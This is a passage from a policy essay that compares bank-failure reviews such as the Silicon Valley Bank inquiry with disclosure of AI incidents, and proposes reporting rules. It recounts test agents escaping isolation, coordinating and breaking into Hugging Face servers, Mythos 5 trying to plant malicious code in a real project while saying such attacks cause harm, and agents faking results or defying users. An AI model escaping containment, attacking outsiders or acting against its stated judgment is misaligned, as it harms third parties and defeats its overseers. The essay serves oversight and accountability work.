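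The agency must then give the report to anyone who requests it under FOIA. It may remove trade secrets and customers' names, but it may not use Exemption 8 to withhold information about the bank or Exemption 5 to withhold internal deliberations. So after a costly failure, the exemption Congress created to keep examination reports secret no longer applies, at least to what the inspector general puts in this report.

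The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (September 25, 2023) traced the bank's failure to rapid growth, a concentrated customer base, uninsured deposits and long-term securities. The staff review had covered many of the same causes five months earlier, but the official in charge of supervision had directed it.

A dollar threshold prevents officials from avoiding a review by deciding that a failure was unexceptional. It also helps researchers compare failures. According to the Federal Reserve's review of SVB (2023), the inspector general studied 35 bank failures in 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted soon enough. The Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion about SVB's examiners. Twelve years of published reviews had evidently not solved the problem, although they had made it easier to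 recognize.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but the main one was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. On July 20, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the next day.

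Hugging Face, the victim, at first disclosed much more than OpenAI, the developer. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. In its full report, published on August 26, OpenAI gave a detailed chronology and said its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers.

The report also disclosed three earlier warnings. Around May 26 an OpenAI team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal software system. The responders applied fixes, and cyber tests resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks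 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of these joined the attack. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

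OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the reviewers paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The larger weakness was the scope, which OpenAI set. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers dealt only briefly with events before July 7, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI to learn why its staff let the test continue after the June alert. The SVB review, by contrast, covered the warnings that came before the run on the bank.

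### When the government's own test goes wrong

The same month, a test by AISI raised the question of the supervisor's conduct more directly. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organizations, and AISI stopped them within about an hour. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

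AISI disclosed the problem publicly on August 4, a week after finding it. It had first notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and it also contacted other affected parties. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

UK AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs it had set up the instructions wrongly, so that the task seemed impossible by legitimate means. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and on October 1 it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

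AISI and Anthropic published fuller explanations in separate analyses on October 23, 87 days after the discovery. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when they added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when they asked it directly, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models they compared, including models from OpenAI, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. These findings concern named models, so customers could use them even if they did not care about the original incident.

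AISI and Anthropic each had a motive to stress the other's part in the incident, since AISI would look better if the fault lay in the model and Anthropic would look better if it lay in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes near the start that AISI had allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards were off, but AISI had already admitted both. AISI also has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel developers to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

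The two organizations let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Without that review, readers would have only the accounts of two interested parties, which is still better than having only one.

### Whether earlier government findings came out

After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published what it had previously told the bank. No government appears to have published its earlier findings on the models in these two incidents. AISI's August account describes the test that went wrong but doesn't include what its testers had previously concluded about Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

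UK AISI had already published findings on older models. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described AISI's methods. Readers could have learned from these papers that AISI was looking for this kind of misbehavior, but not whether it had seen warning signs in the models that later misbehaved.

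U.S. officials had paused CAISI's public reports in June. CAISI may also have had nothing to release about the main model in the Hugging Face case, because pre-deployment testing is for models intended for release and OpenAI had built this one only for research. But outsiders cannot tell whether American testers had seen the danger, had missed it or had never had access to the model, and each possibility would call for a different remedy. After an incident, the agency should therefore at least disclose whether it had tested the model and for which dangers.

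### The clocks side by side

The table shows when several deadlines and actual intervals would have ended if each had begun on July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

| Clock | Length | End date | Who gets the information | Law in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first public notice | 1 day | July 21 | Everyone | Not a legal deadline |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 23 | The state | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
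| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 | The state, in confidence | In force |
| Reports by OpenAI and METR | 37 days | August 26 | Everyone | Not a legal deadline |
| Federal Reserve's SVB review | 49 days | September 7 | Everyone | Not a legal deadline |
| Inspector general's review | 6 months | January 20, 2027 | The agency, then anyone who asks | In force, for banks only |

OpenAI's first notice came before both state deadlines. Its full report came 46 days after the break-in began, and the Federal Reserve's came 49 days after SVB failed. The bigger difference was that the Federal Reserve also released its earlier warnings to the bank, and an inspector general then had to check the agency's work.

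Only one of the two state laws, California's, was in force, and it may not have applied. That law makes losing control of a model reportable only if someone is hurt or killed, and covers a model that deceives its developer only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The state keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had filed one.

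Both state reporting deadlines also start too late if the developer is not checking for incidents. The earliest of the three test break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 dated from April, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it occurred in January, and a 72-hour deadline does little good after such a delay. The rule should therefore also require developers to search the records of risky tests soon after each test, perhaps within 30 days.

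### What should count as an incident

A bank failure is easy to identify, and the loss to the insurance fund is measured in dollars. AI developers usually stay in business after an incident and keep selling their models. A dollar threshold would also have excluded the AISI case, in which nobody found any harm but the public learned something important about how the models behave.

A better trigger would be an event that a judge can confirm without estimating the damage. The rule could apply whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission, or tries to attack or deceive a real person outside the test. Both July cases would qualify, whether the developer or the government ran the test. The rule should also cover serious harm by people who misuse a model, if government testers had examined the model for that danger.

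After an incident, the government should disclose only the relevant findings. If a model breaks into a company's network, for example, the agency should release its earlier findings on the model's cyber skills and safeguards, but it need not release its findings on biological weapons.

The agency also cannot publish everything at once, the way the Federal Reserve could with a bank that had closed, because the model may still be in use. Suppose testers found a way around a model's safeguards in May, and criminals used a different way in August to break into a hospital's computers. Publishing the May method could help someone attack another hospital. But the agency could immediately say that it had judged the safeguards weak, when it had told the developer, and what the developer had done since. It could release the method once the weakness was fixed, or at the final deadline suggested earlier.

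OpenAI's prototype was more like a failed bank, because the company deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Nobody can misuse a model that no longer runs, but related models may have the same weaknesses. OpenAI also stopped training and running the models derived from the prototype. The agency should therefore check the developer's other models before it publishes a working method.

### Why near misses should count

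OpenAI's three warnings show how much the reporting deadline matters. If companies had been required to report agents taking over an internal system, the reporting period would have begun with the discovery on July 5. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell officials by July 8, three days before the break-in, while a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

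An official who received the report might have filed it without acting on it. Still, a legal duty to report usually forces somebody senior to read about the problem. OpenAI says that when it responded to the July 5 takeover, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

Developers should not have to publish every near miss. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied users, escaped a test environment or faked results. A developer that expected press coverage of each such case would have a reason to monitor its tests less closely.

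The rule could instead require a confidential report within 72 hours whenever a control meant to isolate or monitor a model fails, even if the failure harms nobody. All three of OpenAI's warnings would probably have required such a report. The agency could publish the number of reports each year. If a full incident followed within 12 months, the agency would release the related near-miss reports with dangerous details removed. The public could then see what officials had known beforehand, as it did with SVB's open findings.

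METR has shown that an organization can go further voluntarily. It disclosed this year's two attacks on its own systems as near misses that others could learn from, although it had little to lose.

### Who should write the review

People involved in an incident should give evidence to the review but should not choose its questions. The Federal Reserve's rule of thumb is to use staff who had not supervised the failed bank, which is a reasonable minimum for a first review. It would not be enough at a small testing agency, where reviewers may work with the testers every day and hope to keep doing so.

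The rule could require two reviews of a serious incident. The developer and the government testers would each publish a factual account within 60 days of discovering the incident. OpenAI and the Federal Reserve both published more than that in less time. An outside reviewer would have six months from the discovery to explain the causes, including how the developer and the government handled earlier warnings. AISI's experiments took almost three months, so a shorter deadline might produce a shallow report.

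In the United States, the Commerce Department's inspector general could lead the second review when CAISI was involved. The office would probably need technical help from an organization such as METR. METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or check the investigations of the worst incidents, and that they be able to run the models involved and study the training data. The inspector general should set the scope and pay the experts, so that their access does not depend on an invitation from the developer.

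In METR's report on Hugging Face, the reviewers acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their account supports giving reviewers a legal right of access, so that they don't have to worry about being invited back.

### What may stay redacted

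Section 38(k) is a good starting point because it lists what the agency may still withhold after a bank fails. For AI, the list could include trade secrets, the names of victims who prefer to stay anonymous, and working attack methods that remain dangerous. It should not include the dates of earlier warnings, the testers' conclusions about the danger that materialized, or officials' reasons for allowing a test or release. There is a fair case for protecting officials' frank opinions before an incident, but afterward people need them to judge how the officials did their job.

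The inspector general should also state in the report what kind of material is missing and whether it affected the conclusions, as METR does. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI made the final decision on redactions. When a developer and a reviewer disagree about a redaction, the inspector general should decide instead, subject to appeal in court.

A statute, or at least the agreement that the developer signs before the test, would have to explicitly authorize these releases and specify what triggers them. The Federal Reserve could publish SVB's files because it regards supervisory information as its own property. But CAISI may have promised confidentiality in its agreements, and a federal criminal statute punishes officials who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

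### Keeping developers candid when the file may open later

A developer has one more reason to keep quiet if it knows its disclosures may become public after an incident. In the earlier worked example, better secrecy left the developer only 1 unit better off disclosing than staying silent, so a 2% chance of a later release that caused it a loss of 50 units would cancel the advantage.

But publishing findings after an incident can also give developers more reason to report weaknesses. Suppose two developers each know of a weakness that later lets a model break into an outsider's network. The first told the government's testers in March and was working on a repair, while the second said nothing. If the outside reviewer publishes what each developer knew and when it told the testers, the first can cite its report in its defense, and the second will be in much more trouble for having hidden the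 weakness. This works only if the reviewer can search the developer's own records, because the government's file would contain nothing about a weakness the developer had concealed.

Developers also need to know in advance what would lead the government to release their test findings. The Federal Reserve described its release of supervisory records on Silicon Valley Bank as a response to exceptional events, so other banks can't predict when it would do the same again. A law that narrowly defined the conditions for release would let a developer estimate the risk before talking to the testers. It would also stop officials from releasing findings about companies they dislike while withholding findings about companies they favor.

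For the same reason, the rule should apply only to information that developers provide after it takes effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have already given CAISI access on the understanding that it would protect what it learned. If Congress opened those files retroactively, it would learn more about past incidents, but developers would have little reason to trust future promises of confidentiality.
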